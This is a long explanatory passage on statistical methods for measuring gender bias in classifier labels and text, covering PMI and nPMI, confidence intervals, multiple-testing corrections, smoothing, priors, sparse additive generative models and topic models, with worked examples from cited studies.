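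The plugin seems to have had little active development since. TensorBoard's release notes for versions 2.1 to 2.16 mention it once, in version 2.9, for a fix to overlapping text, and do not announce its removal. TensorBoard itself has continued. NewReleases' *TensorBoard 2.20.0* lists a 2025 release without mentioning the plugin, and PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, has a test build from October 2025. The plugin may therefore still work.

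### Is a broader ranking a better one?

On their conference poster, Aka and colleagues argue that nPMI is preferable because it was the only measure to detect gender bias in both rare and common labels. The counts support the claim that nPMI's list is broader than those of PMI and demographic parity, but a broad list isn't necessarily correct. An auditor could also get a mixture of rare and common labels by picking 100 at random, or by taking 50 from the PMI list and 50 from the demographic parity list.

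The range for nPMI also makes its list look more balanced than it is. Its upper end, 270,748, is the count that the appendix gives for the label "woman", so the most common label in nPMI's top 100 appears to be a gender label, which is associated with women by definition. That label alone accounts for about a fifth of the label uses behind the average of 13,869. If breadth were the only criterion, the base-rate variant would do better, because its range extends to 562,445. In another version of their abstract, Aka and colleagues nevertheless single out the form of nPMI that divides by the joint probability.

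The researchers also write that an ideal measure should capture gender bias equally well for "car" and "Nissan Maxima", although "car" is a much more common label. With exact probabilities, the PMI gap meets this standard. nPMI does not, because it scores the rarer of two equally skewed labels lower, and so can understate a real bias in the rarer label.

The best argument for nPMI is that auditors can review only a small part of a list of 20,000 labels, and nPMI puts both rare and common labels near the top, which makes its ranking a reasonable place to start. Aka and colleagues argue that common labels with smaller skews still need checking if the test photographs resemble those the model will be used on. Results such as "Lipstick" and "Mascara" also show that nPMI finds recognisable associations, though the other measures do too. These associations may come from the photographs, the classifier's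 errors, or both.

Aka and colleagues leave open whether nPMI is useful in small label spaces, such as loan decisions. Its main advantage would largely disappear there, because an auditor has almost nothing to rank when a model only approves or rejects applications. They also suggest using the relationships between objects in an image. Without these, "Lipstick" in a photograph of a couple counts towards both "woman" and "man", whoever is wearing it. On the poster, they call for ways to remove unwanted associations during training.

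The most important question for the study's conclusion is how nPMI would compare with fairness measures that use ground truth on a dataset with complete labels. Such a comparison could show whether the classifier makes more errors for one gender than for the other on the labels that nPMI ranks highest. The study shows that the choice of measure largely determines which labels an auditor sees, but without this comparison it can't show which measure finds the most serious biases.

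## Statistical errors with rare labels and many comparisons

Every count depends on which photographs or texts happen to be in the collection. For a common label, another sample would give nearly the same rates. But a label that occurs only a handful of times with each gender can have one of the largest gaps in the ranking by chance alone. Such gaps are more likely to appear when an audit compares many labels, such as 20,000.

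PMI is especially sensitive to small counts because it uses a logarithm. Increasing a count from 5,000 to 5,001 raises its logarithm by only 0.0002, while increasing it from 1 to 2 raises it by 0.69. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a label that never occurs with one of the identities has an infinite PMI gap.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, ran into this problem when they looked for the words that distinguished Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. They used the log odds ratio, which nearly equals the PMI gap when words are rare. When they kept infinite scores, the words ranked most partisan were those that only one party used, such as "bankruptcy" for Democrats and "industry" for Republicans. Finite scores could also be misleading. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of Democrats, but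 for "April" the ratio was 7.4.

### The standard error of a PMI gap

Valentini and colleagues offer a way to calculate how far chance could have moved a gap. Suppose a label occurs a times with the first identity and b times with the second, while c and d items have the first and second identity without the label. The PMI gap is

G = ln [ (a/(a + c)) / (b/(b + d)) ]

and the log odds ratio is ln [ (a/c) / (b/d) ]. If the label is rare in both groups, a + c is almost equal to c, and b + d to d, so the two measures nearly coincide. The log odds ratio has a well-established standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error:

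SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

The last two terms are negligible because c and d are large. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the assumptions hold, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true value.

In the earlier invented example, label A occurred 9 times with "woman" and once with "man", in two groups of 100,000 photographs each. Its gap is 2.20 and its standard error is √(1/9 + 1), or 1.05, so the interval runs from about 0.13 to 4.26. This means the model could be giving the label to women's photographs from 1.1 to 71 times as often as to men's. For label B, with 15,000 and 5,000 co-occurrences, the same calculation gives a range of 2.9 to 3.1 times.

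Even the wide interval for A is approximate, because the formula assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution, which is not true when a count is 1. Since the groups are the same size, an exact calculation can treat the ten photographs as ten coin tosses, which gives a range from 1.2 to about 395 times.

The standard error depends mostly on the smaller count. If b is 1, the standard error stays above 1 however large a becomes. An auditor needs about 200 co-occurrences with each identity to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

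Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives a similar formula for a single PMI score. With n_xy for the number of items that have both labels, n_x and n_y for the totals of each, and N for the size of the collection, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

1/n_xy − 1/n_x − 1/n_y + 2n_xy/(n_x n_y) − 1/N.

Fan also proves that the estimate's distribution approaches a normal one as the collection grows, and that its average error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For label A, which the model used 20 times in a million photographs, the standard error is 0.25 for the score with "woman" and 0.97 for the score with "man". Both scores use the same estimate of the label's base rate, so their errors are correlated, and an auditor can't add the two variances to get an interval for the gap. Doing so would give a standard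 error of 1.01 instead of 1.05. The formula from Valentini and colleagues avoids this problem because the base rate cancels out.

Fan's simulations provide limited support for the formula. Rare word pairs did not match it, and Fan left them out of the variance check, although auditors need the formula most for those pairs. Among the more frequent pairs, the simulated standard error was only 0.85 to 0.9 times the predicted one when the words were independent. This gap may come from a mistake in the check, because the simulation's formula adds the terms for n_x and n_y instead of subtracting them, and omits the fourth term. For two independent words that each appear in 5% of the text windows, those errors alone would produce a ratio of 0.91, and at 10% a ratio of 0.83.

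### Tests on Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues compared the PMI gap with two common kinds of word embeddings, GloVe and skip-gram, on the 2014 Wikipedia text from the "nurse" example. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. A word's gender score in an embedding is its average similarity to a set of female words minus its average similarity to a set of male words.

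Across 44 occupations, the PMI gap had a correlation of 0.69 with the percentage of US workers who were women, compared with 0.71 for both kinds of embedding. When the researchers gave precise estimates more weight, the correlation for PMI rose to 0.79. They wrote in 2021 that this adjustment was not feasible for embeddings, but they made it in the later conference version, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2023), by repeatedly resampling the lists of gendered words.

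The ratio for "nurse" barely changes in the 2023 version and still rounds to 3.73. The table gives the correlations from *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, with the weighted figures in brackets.

| Comparison | Words | PMI gap | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of each occupation | 44 | 0.69 (0.79) | 0.70 (0.67) | 0.70 (0.78) |
| Women's share of people with each name | 50 | 0.78 (0.75) | 0.74 (0.79) | 0.77 (0.76) |
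| People's ratings of how feminine words are | 4,642 | 0.50 (0.44) | 0.44 (0.59) | 0.50 (0.66) |

The weighted correlation of 0.79 is therefore no evidence that PMI is better than embeddings, since skip-gram reaches 0.78. Weighting also lowers PMI's correlation in two of the three rows, whereas it should raise all three if imprecise estimates were the main reason for disagreement with the outside data. The results do show that a simple ratio of counts tracks women's share of occupations and names about as well as the more complicated methods.

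These correlations do not test whether the confidence intervals are the right width. The standard error assumes that co-occurrences are independent, but an article about one nurse may contain "nurse" near "she" dozens of times. Those repetitions provide less information than the same number of mentions in separate articles, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives. Photographs have the same problem when many come from one wedding or football match. Fan acknowledges that natural text violates the independence assumption and describes the results as a theoretical benchmark.

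### What 20,000 tests do

A significance test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the label had no true skew. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. For label A, the gap divided by its standard error is 2.08, which gives a p-value of 0.037.

That would be modest evidence if A were the only label tested. But if an auditor tests 20,000 labels and none has any true skew, about 1,000 will have p-values below 0.05, and about 740 will look at least as skewed as A. If the auditor publishes only the most extreme results, they will look like plausible stereotypes even though they came entirely from chance.

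The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20,000 labels, the threshold becomes 0.05/20,000, or 0.0000025. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, but many real associations fail to reach the threshold. With two groups of equal size, a label that occurs in fewer than 20 gender-tagged photographs can't pass even if every one of them shows a woman. The chance that 19 fair coin tosses come up all heads or all tails is about 0.0000038, which is above the threshold.

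The choice of test also matters at a threshold as strict as Bonferroni's. Under the standard-error approximation, a label that occurs once with "man" must occur about 114 times with "woman" to pass, whereas the exact coin-toss calculation requires only 24. An auditor who combines the approximation with Bonferroni will therefore miss rare labels for which the evidence is strong.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. They define the false discovery rate as the expected proportion of false alarms among the results declared significant. To keep it at or below 5%, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position i at which

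p(i) ≤ (i/m) × 0.05.

The analyst then declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their method with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The four smallest p-values were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095, and the fourth was for deaths in hospital. The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/15, or 0.0033, so only the first three pass. Benjamini and Hochberg's method compares the fourth with 4/15 × 0.05, or 0.013, so the reduction in deaths also passes. No larger p-value meets its threshold.

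If 400 of 20,000 labels passed, the effective threshold would be 0.001, and the auditor could expect at most about 20 false alarms among them. This suits an audit in which people will examine each flagged label. Benjamini and Hochberg give a similar use, screening chemicals for possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the next stage. But the 5% applies to the whole list, so if the auditor sorts the 400 labels by PMI gap and reads only the top 20, rare labels will be overrepresented and the proportion of false alarms may be higher.

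Neither correction shows whether an association is large enough to matter. If a label occurs 10,500 times with women and 10,000 times with men, in groups of equal size, its rate for women is only 5% higher, but its p-value is about 0.0005, far smaller than A's. An auditor needs both the interval, which gives the plausible sizes of the gap, and the test, which guards against mistaking chance for a real gap.

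### Minimum counts and smoothing

The easiest remedy is to leave out labels below a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that this usually shifts the problem to labels just above the minimum. They cite a published list of baby names that best signal educated parents, which included only names that occurred at least 10 times. They suspect that the top names, such as "Lucienne", barely passed that minimum. The rarest remaining labels still have the noisiest scores and tend to fill both ends of the ranking.

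Desimone and Alonso Alemany (2026), in *Contrastive Analysis of Linguistic Representations in Large Language Model Outputs*, studied Spanish stories that a language model wrote about people with and without disabilities. They required at least 40 occurrences for single words, 20 for phrases with two content words, 15 for three and 10 for four. They also discarded PMI gaps smaller than 0.5, which was about one standard deviation of the gaps they found when they split the stories at random. Both cut-offs are lenient. If chance errors are roughly normal, about a third of expressions with no true skew would exceed one standard deviation. A phrase that occurs 10 times has a standard error of at least 0.63, which is larger than the 0.5 cut-off. Experts make the final judgement by reading the highest-scoring passages, so a false alarm mainly wastes their time.

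Smoothing keeps rare labels but adds a small number to every count so that no logarithm is infinite. The size of that number can determine the ranking. Valentini and colleagues used 0.5 in one study and 0.01 in another. The table shows PMI gaps for four labels in two large groups of equal size.

| Count with "woman" | Count with "man" | No smoothing | Add 0.01 | Add 0.5 | Add 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
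| 1 | 0 | Infinite | 4.62 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0 | Infinite | 6.80 | 2.94 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 1.85 | 0.55 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Adding 0.01 makes the scores finite but still ranks a label seen once far above one seen 20,000 times. Adding 0.5 ranks the two equally, and adding 10 ranks the common label first but almost erases the rare ones. Desimone and Alonso Alemany instead replaced each infinite score with the largest finite one, so every expression that never occurs in one group ties for first place, regardless of how often it occurs in the other.

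### Priors and weighted scores

Monroe and colleagues make smoothing an explicit statistical assumption by using a Dirichlet prior, which is a starting belief about how often each word occurs. The prior works like imaginary counts added to the real ones. If α is the imaginary count for a word, the standard error of its log odds ratio is approximately √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)). They divide the log odds ratio by this standard error to get a z-score, then rank words by it.

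In the abortion speeches, adding 0.5 to each count still left obscure words at the top. Ranking by z-score brought out words that fit the parties' known positions, such as words about babies for Republicans and about women and their right to choose for Democrats. Some very common words, such as "the" and "of", still ranked too high. Monroe and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger prior, with imaginary counts proportional to how often senators used each word across all topics. This pulls both parties' rates towards the general rate, so a word needs more evidence to count as partisan.

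When the imaginary counts are proportional to general frequency, the prior pulls every word's rate towards its general rate by the same fraction, whether the word is rare or common, so most of the protection against rare words comes from dividing by the standard error. This division heavily favours common labels. Without a prior, label A has a z-score of 2.08 and label B about 70. The label whose rate is only 5% higher for women scores 3.5, which ranks it above A despite A's ninefold ratio. An auditor still needs to estimate the size of a gap, because a z-score measures only how certain they can be that some gap exists.

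Other scores, such as local mutual information, multiply PMI by how often the two items occur together, so common phrases can dominate the result. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) shows this with a dataset of sentence pairs, each labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The two-word phrase with the highest score for contradiction was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences were in contradictions, which made up about a third of all pairs.

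Román Jaimes replaced the frequency with its logarithm:

ln(count of the pair) × PMI

"Nobody is" then ranked first, and it occurred only in contradictions. Explicit negations made up five of the top 15 phrases, up from one. Under this formula, a pair that occurs once scores zero, because ln 1 is 0. Like nPMI, though, the score does not convert into a ratio of rates.

### Synonyms and nested labels

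All these methods treat each label as a separate concept, but large label spaces contain many synonyms. Suppose a concept occurs 36 times with women and 12 times with men, in groups of equal size. Its rate is three times as high for women, and the p-value is 0.001. If the model spreads these cases evenly over four synonyms, each occurs 9 times with women and 3 times with men. The ratio is still three, but each p-value is now 0.10, so an auditor who tests the labels one at a time finds no significant difference. Valentini and colleagues found a real case in Wikipedia, where "nurture" had a statistically significant gender gap but its rarer synonym "nourish" did not. The test could not determine whether "nourish" was unbiased or there was too little data to detect a bias.

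Nested labels cause the opposite problem. A model may tag the same photograph "cosmetics", "lipstick" and "face", so one chance excess of women among those photographs produces several false alarms. The overlap also makes a single association look like several independent findings. The Bonferroni correction remains valid, but it is stricter than necessary because there are fewer than 20,000 separate questions. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof requires the tests of unskewed labels to be independent, so it does not cover overlapping labels.

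Shuffling can account for overlap between labels. The auditor randomly reassigns the gender tags among the photographs, leaves all other tags in place to preserve their overlap, and recalculates every score. After many repetitions, the highest score from each shuffle shows how high a score chance can produce in that collection. This assumes that the photographs are independent, so near-duplicates have to be shuffled as a group.

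Merging labels reduces both problems. Desimone and Alonso Alemany reduce words to their dictionary forms and combine all phrases that have the same content words, in any order. The Spanish for "faced several obstacles" and "obstacles that he had faced" therefore share one count. They acknowledge that this can mix meanings, since "adequate determination" is merged with phrases in which "adequate" describes something other than the determination. Merging can also hide a bias completely. If one job title occurs 90 times with women and 30 with men, and a related title occurs 30 times with women and 90 with men, the merged label occurs 120 times with each and shows no gap. The auditor should choose the groups before looking at the scores, because otherwise it is easy to keep merging labels until the scores show the result the auditor prefers.

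Word embeddings merge words less directly, by giving synonyms similar lists of numbers so that they share evidence. But embeddings can also produce gaps where none exist. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) randomly shuffled all the words in Wikipedia, which destroyed every real association. Both kinds of embedding still showed a strong male bias in common words. The PMI gap showed no clear dependence on frequency, but it skewed slightly male throughout. The paper suggests that this is because male words are more frequent, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in the text and "she" 3.5 million. With exact probabilities the PMI gap in shuffled text would be zero, so even this simpler measure needs to be checked against data with no real associations.

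## Generative models of word choice

Smoothing and minimum counts adjust a table of counts. A generative model describes how writers choose words, and can include a similar adjustment. It can also separate gender from other influences, such as whether the person is a king or a waiter, and include hidden variables such as sentiment.

### A background plus deviations

Earlier generative models of text usually learned a complete list of word probabilities for each group of documents. Eisenstein, Ahmed and Xing (2011), in *Sparse Additive Generative Models of Text*, objected that this wastes data, because the model has to learn separately for every group that "the" and "of" are common. Their sparse additive generative model has one background list and records only how each group departs from it. For a word w and a group g,

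p(w | g) = exp(m_w + η_g(w)) / Z_g

Here m_w is the logarithm of the word's background frequency, and η_g(w) is the group's deviation for that word. Dividing by Z_g, the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If Z_g is close to 1, a deviation of zero leaves a word at about its background frequency, a deviation of 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) roughly doubles that frequency, and a deviation of −0.69 roughly halves it.

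Because the deviations are logarithms, adding them multiplies their effects on a word's probability. If a blog post's topic makes "carbon" twice as likely and the blogger's politics make it three times as likely, the two together make it about six times as likely. Where the effects don't multiply, the analyst can add another deviation for that combination of topic and politics.

"Sparse" means that most deviations are exactly zero. One way to achieve this is an L1 penalty, which subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute deviations from the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data). Eisenstein and colleagues give a formula for how fast the log-likelihood changes as a word's deviation rises. The rate is the word's observed count in the group minus the count the model predicts. A deviation therefore stays at zero unless the observed count differs from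 the background prediction by more than λ. A positive deviation is fitted as if there were no penalty and the word had occurred λ fewer times.

The table applies this to three invented words in a large group of texts, ignoring small changes in Z_g.

| Word | Expected count | Observed count | Deviation without penalty | Deviation with λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| B | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
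| C | 2 | 5 | 0.92 | 0 |

The penalty moves the common word B ahead of the rare word A and removes C from the list. The imaginary counts that Monroe and colleagues used also pull scores towards zero, but do not set any to exactly zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested a version with a related prior that doesn't require choosing λ. The task was to identify which of 20 online discussion groups each message came from, using a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Their model was more accurate than the standard one at every sample size, and by more than 10 percentage points when training data was scarce. It set 90% of the deviations to zero when trained on all 11,269 training messages, and over 98% when trained on the smallest sample. The advantage was smaller in a pilot experiment with a 10,000-word vocabulary, which suggests that much of the advantage came from handling rare words well.

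### Adding the noun and a hidden sentiment

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* extends this model to descriptions of women and men. The data consists of pairs of a gendered noun and an adjective that modifies it, such as "daughter" and "pretty". A parser, software that analyses grammar, finds the pairs. From "the brave woman met the tired man", it would extract "brave" with "woman" and "tired" with "man", whereas a bag of words would link both adjectives to both nouns. The researchers fitted separate models to verbs.

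For an adjective w, a noun n and a sentiment s, the model is

p(w, n, s) = p(w | s, n) p(s | n) p(n).

The last factor is the probability of the noun. The middle one is the probability that a description of that noun is positive, negative or neutral. Both have free parameters, so any noun can have any frequency and any mixture of sentiments. The first factor, the choice of adjective, is a sparse additive model with three deviations for each noun. For "stewardesses" it is

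p(w | s, stewardesses) ∝ exp[ m_w + η_steward(w, s) + η_female(w, s) + η_plural(w, s) ].

"Steward" and "stewardess" share the first deviation, all female nouns share the second, and all plural nouns share the third.

This lets the model separate gender from occupation or rank, which PMI can't do. Suppose that kings make up 10% of the male nouns in a collection and queens 5% of the female nouns, and that "royal" makes up 4% of the adjectives for each and never describes anyone else. "Royal" then makes up 0.4% of men's adjectives and 0.2% of women's, so the PMI gap is −0.69, even though writers use "royal" equally often for kings and queens. The full model can explain the same data with one deviation that "king" and "queen" share, and no deviation for gender.

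Since the books have no sentiment labels, the researchers sum over the three possibilities:

p(w, n) = Σ_s p(w | s, n) p(s | n) p(n)

### Making the hidden variable mean sentiment

This sum doesn't require the three hidden classes to be sentiments. They could come to represent royalty, family and appearance if that fitted the data better. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) describes the general problem that when a model is fitted only for likelihood, its hidden variables may end up explaining "irrelevant but common correlations".

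Posterior regularisation penalises a model when the values it infers for the hidden variables depart from what the analyst expects. For example, an analyst training a model to label parts of speech may know that every sentence should have at least one verb. The penalty favours parameters for which the expected number of verbs in each sentence is at least one, without making the model more complicated.

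In the study of gendered language, the expectation comes from a sentiment lexicon. For each adjective, the lexicon gives a distribution q(s | w) over the three sentiments, and the fitted model implies a distribution p(s | w). The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_s q(s | w) ln [ q(s | w) / p(s | w) ]

The divergence is zero when the lexicon and the model agree. If the lexicon lists an adjective as 80% positive, 10% negative and 10% neutral, and the model implies 40%, 30% and 30%, the divergence is 0.33.

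An overlapping team (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) built the lexicon in *Combining Sentiment Lexica with a Multi-View Variational Autoencoder* by merging six existing lexicons that used different rating scales. Each word starts with one vote for each of three sentiments, and every lexicon that includes the word divides one more vote among them. Ratings with little support therefore carry less weight. A word that appears in only one lexicon can be at most 50% positive (two votes out of four), while a word in all six can reach 78% (seven out of nine).

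When Hoyle and colleagues used average word scores to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the merged lexicon was right 73.4% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the best single lexicon. Word ratings are evidently a rough guide to what a writer means. They also ignore context, so "fair" has the same rating whether it means "just" or "beautiful".

Ganchev and colleagues point out that their method becomes ordinary training on labelled data if the analyst permits only one distribution over the hidden variables. The lexicon supplies one distribution for each adjective, so a strong penalty makes sentiment almost a labelled property of words.

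### The full objective

The model's parameters should maximise

Σ_{n,w} p̂(w, n) ln p(w, n) − α Σ |η| − β Σ_w KL( q(s | w) ‖ p(s | w) ).

The first term is the log-likelihood, averaged over all pairs, where p̂(w, n) is the observed share of each pair. The second is the L1 penalty and the third is the sentiment penalty. The formula in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* adds the penalties instead of subtracting them, and *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, which applies the model to words generated by language models, does the same. Maximising that formula would reward large deviations and disagreement with the lexicon, and minimising it would make the observed pairs as improbable as possible. The signs are probably a notation error, because the published results contain recognisable sentiments.

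The researchers tried five values of α, from 0 to 0.01, and eight of β, from 0.00001 to 100, and averaged the results, so they could not choose whichever setting gave the most striking lists. But the settings produce very different models. The observed shares add up to 1, so α equals λ divided by the number of pairs, which was about 37 million for adjectives. If the code follows the formula, even the smallest non-zero α corresponds to a λ of 370 pairs, and the largest to 370,000. At the larger values of α, the word counts alone would leave nearly every gender deviation at zero. Much of what the averages show about rarer adjectives must then come from the runs without an L1 penalty, or from the influence of the sentiment lexicon.

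### The simplest version is PMI

Suppose the analyst removes the sentiments and both penalties, and keeps gender as the only feature of a noun. With a separate deviation for every word and gender, the model can match the observed rates exactly. If the background is each word's overall frequency, so that m_w = ln p̂(w), the proof takes two lines:

p̂(w | g) = exp(m_w + η_g(w)) / Z_g

η_g(w) = ln [ p̂(w | g) / p̂(w) ] + ln Z_g = PMI(w, g) + ln Z_g

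The last term is the same for every word, so ranking words by deviation within each gender gives the same order as ranking them by PMI. The term can differ between genders, so if an analyst subtracts the deviation for men from the deviation for women, the order of the words still matches the PMI gap, but a difference of zero does not necessarily mean equal rates. The log-likelihood ratio gap has the same weakness.

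The simple version also has PMI's problems with small counts, so any advantage over PMI has to come from the penalties, the additional features of the noun, or the hidden sentiment.

### What the additions assume

The researchers required all deviations to be zero or positive, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues had also allowed negative ones. If both signs were allowed, a negative deviation for "pregnant" in the negative class could cancel out a positive one in the positive class, and neither number would mean much by itself.

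With this restriction, the model cannot directly represent that writers avoid a word. It could do so indirectly by raising every other word, but the L1 penalty discourages this. If writers use an adjective for women at half its general rate, its deviation for women is zero, the same as for a neutral adjective. The difference can appear only as a positive deviation for men, which will be small because the collection contains 62.7 million male nouns and 30.2 million female ones. With those proportions, an adjective used for women at half its general rate has a PMI with men of only 0.22, while one used for men at half its general rate has a PMI with women of 0.71.

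The larger number of male nouns may also partly explain why, in the published lists of positive adjectives, most of the adjectives for women have deviations above 2.5 and most of those for men do not. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that writers stereotype women more strongly. The researchers report largely the same results when they allowed negative deviations.

The model also assumes that the effects of gender and noun add up. Being female then changes the logarithm of the odds of "old" relative to other adjectives by the same amount for a waitress as for a queen. Results from political blogs give some reason to doubt such assumptions. Eisenstein and colleagues predicted whether blogs were left-wing or right-wing from their topics and words. In pilot experiments, performance fell substantially when they removed the deviations for combinations of topic and ideology, even though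 99.3% of those deviations were zero.

### Descriptions of men and women in 3.5 million books

The pairs come from 3.5 million English books dating from 1520 to 2008. Goldberg and Orwant parsed the books and published counts of small grammatical fragments in *A Dataset of Syntactic-Ngrams over Time*. They report 345 billion words, but *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* gives the total as 11 billion and does not explain the difference. That paper extracts about 37 million noun-adjective pairs, 41 million subject-verb pairs, and 14 million object-verb pairs.

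Goldberg and Orwant left out any fragment that occurred fewer than 10 times in the collection. If an adjective modified "man" 50 times and "woman" 9 times, only the pair with "man" would remain, as if the adjective never described women. Since male nouns are about twice as common, the cut-off probably removes more of the rare adjectives for women, and no later penalty can restore them.

The resulting word lists are easy to recognise as stereotypes. Positive adjectives for women include "beautiful", "lovely" and "chaste", and those for men include "brave", "responsible" and "rational". The neutral adjectives for men are harder to interpret. Many are words like "feudal", "Prussian" and "Merovingian", probably because the 23 noun pairs include king and queen, emperor and empress, and four other pairs of titles. "Grand" is on the positive lists for both men and women, with a deviation of 2.6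 in both, because the scores compare each gender with the background, not with the other gender.

To test the pattern statistically, the researchers took the 200 adjectives with the largest deviations for each gender and sentiment and sorted them using a resource that divides adjectives into 13 senses, such as body, mind and behaviour. They then used a permutation test, shuffling the adjectives between the women's and men's lists to find how large a difference chance would produce. Positive adjectives for women concerned the body more often than those for men (p < 0.03). Verbs with women as their subject also concerned the body more often, but verbs with women or men as their object showed no significant differences.

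This is good evidence that the two lists differ in theme. It is weaker evidence about how often readers encounter the stereotype, because a rare word like "beauteous" counts as much as "beautiful". The shuffling also treats adjectives as independent, although several are near-synonyms that probably rose or fell together. Some words about the body, such as "fertile", may reflect biology more than prejudice.

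The researchers removed the hidden sentiment variable from the model and looked up the 200 highest-scoring words for each gender in the lexicon. Overall, descriptions of women were neither significantly more positive nor more negative than those of men. The only significant difference was that men's adjectives were more often neutral. The variable is still useful for sorting words into positive and negative lists.

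### Comparison with human judgements

The researchers also compared the model's output with psychologists' surveys of gender stereotypes. For 63 adjectives labelled as stereotypically male or female in a 1975 study, the rank correlation was 0.59. For 300 adjectives with graded ratings from two later studies, it was only 0.33, and 64% of the words were associated with the same gender in both the model and the ratings. Guessing would match about 50% if the words were evenly split between the genders.

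Some of the disagreement comes from what writers consider worth mentioning. People rate "effeminate" as a highly feminine word, but in these books it describes only men. A correct measure of how writers use words would therefore not agree perfectly with the ratings.

The study does not report how well PMI alone would have matched the same ratings. In the Wikipedia study by Valentini and colleagues, the PMI gap correlated at 0.50 with ratings of femininity, but that study used different texts and different rated words. The model's match with human ratings supports the claim that it finds real stereotypes, but does not show that its added complexity finds them more accurately than PMI alone.

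### Topic models

The models above begin with a list of genders and a list of sentiments. A topic model instead infers the themes of a collection from the words that tend to appear together. The most widely used is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which represents every document as a mixture of topics and every topic as a distribution over words. To generate a document, LDA first draws the share θ_k of each topic k. For each word, it picks a topic according to those shares, then picks a word from that topic's distribution β_k. The probability of a word in the document is

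p(w | document) = Σ_k θ_k β_k(w).

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* notes that the study could also have used LDA, and that choosing the sparse additive model was mainly a matter of taste. But the two models give an auditor different kinds of results. Standard LDA has no variable for gender, so the analyst usually fits the topics first and then compares how common they are in each group.

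Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, measured gender bias in stories written by GPT-3. They prompted the model with sentences about characters from 402 contemporary novels, inferred each character's gender mainly from pronouns, and fitted a 50-topic model to the generated stories and excerpts from the novels. For each topic, they subtracted its average share in stories about men from its average share in stories about women. This difference is a demographic parity gap that uses topics instead of labels.

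Some prompts may themselves have suggested stereotyped stories, so Lucy and Bamman repeated the comparison with prompts that did not reveal a gender. They paired stories in which GPT-3 had continued the same sentence with "she" in one and "he" in the other. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Topic | All stories | Stories with the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Appearance | 0.7 | 0.6 |
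| Politics | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| War | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The pattern held in the matched comparison, although the gaps for family and politics fell by half or more. This comparison still can't show whether the pronoun influenced the plot or the plot influenced the pronoun, because GPT-3 generated both. A story that has already turned to family life may be more likely to continue with "she". Topics can also include gendered words. The most probable words in the appearance topic include "woman" and "girl", so some of its association with female characters is true by definition.

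Topics make a large label space much easier to read. *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (2020) condensed descriptions of thousands of recurring story devices into 75 topics. The topics that leaned female concerned motherhood, appearance and sexuality, while those that leaned male included science, religion, war and money. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *Semi-Supervised Topic Modeling for Gender Bias Discovery in English and Swedish*, recommend using statistical methods this way, to reduce a collection to a size people can interpret by close reading. But the analyst has to choose the number of topics and interpret each one, and can miss differences in word choice within a topic.

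LDA also has trouble with rare words. When Eisenstein and colleagues fitted 50 topics to a set of research papers, LDA's topics differed most in their use of the rarest words, even with smoothing. In a version of LDA that used sparse deviations, topics differed very little on those words, and the model predicted unseen papers better than standard LDA with 25 or 50 topics.

That version can also include the group. The logarithm of a word's probability is then the sum of its background frequency and separate deviations for the topic, the group and the combination of the two, minus a normalising constant. The deviation for the combination could show, for example, that stories about family use different words for mothers and fathers. *Neural Models for Documents with Metadata* (2017) uses the same idea in a neural network that can handle several kinds of information about each document.

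Topic models are also related to sparse autoencoders, the networks that Girrbach and colleagues used to find themes in image captions. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from an embedding D, the list of numbers by which a model represents a text or image. A sparse autoencoder approximates D as a sum of learned features, with strengths a that are zero or positive, by minimising

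‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β‖a‖₁,

where each column of W is one feature and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second term is an L1 penalty, this time on how strongly each feature is present. Girrbach and Akata derive this formula from a version of LDA in which topics contribute directions instead of words. The derivation is not exact, since one step treats a parameter as large and a later step sets it to 1.

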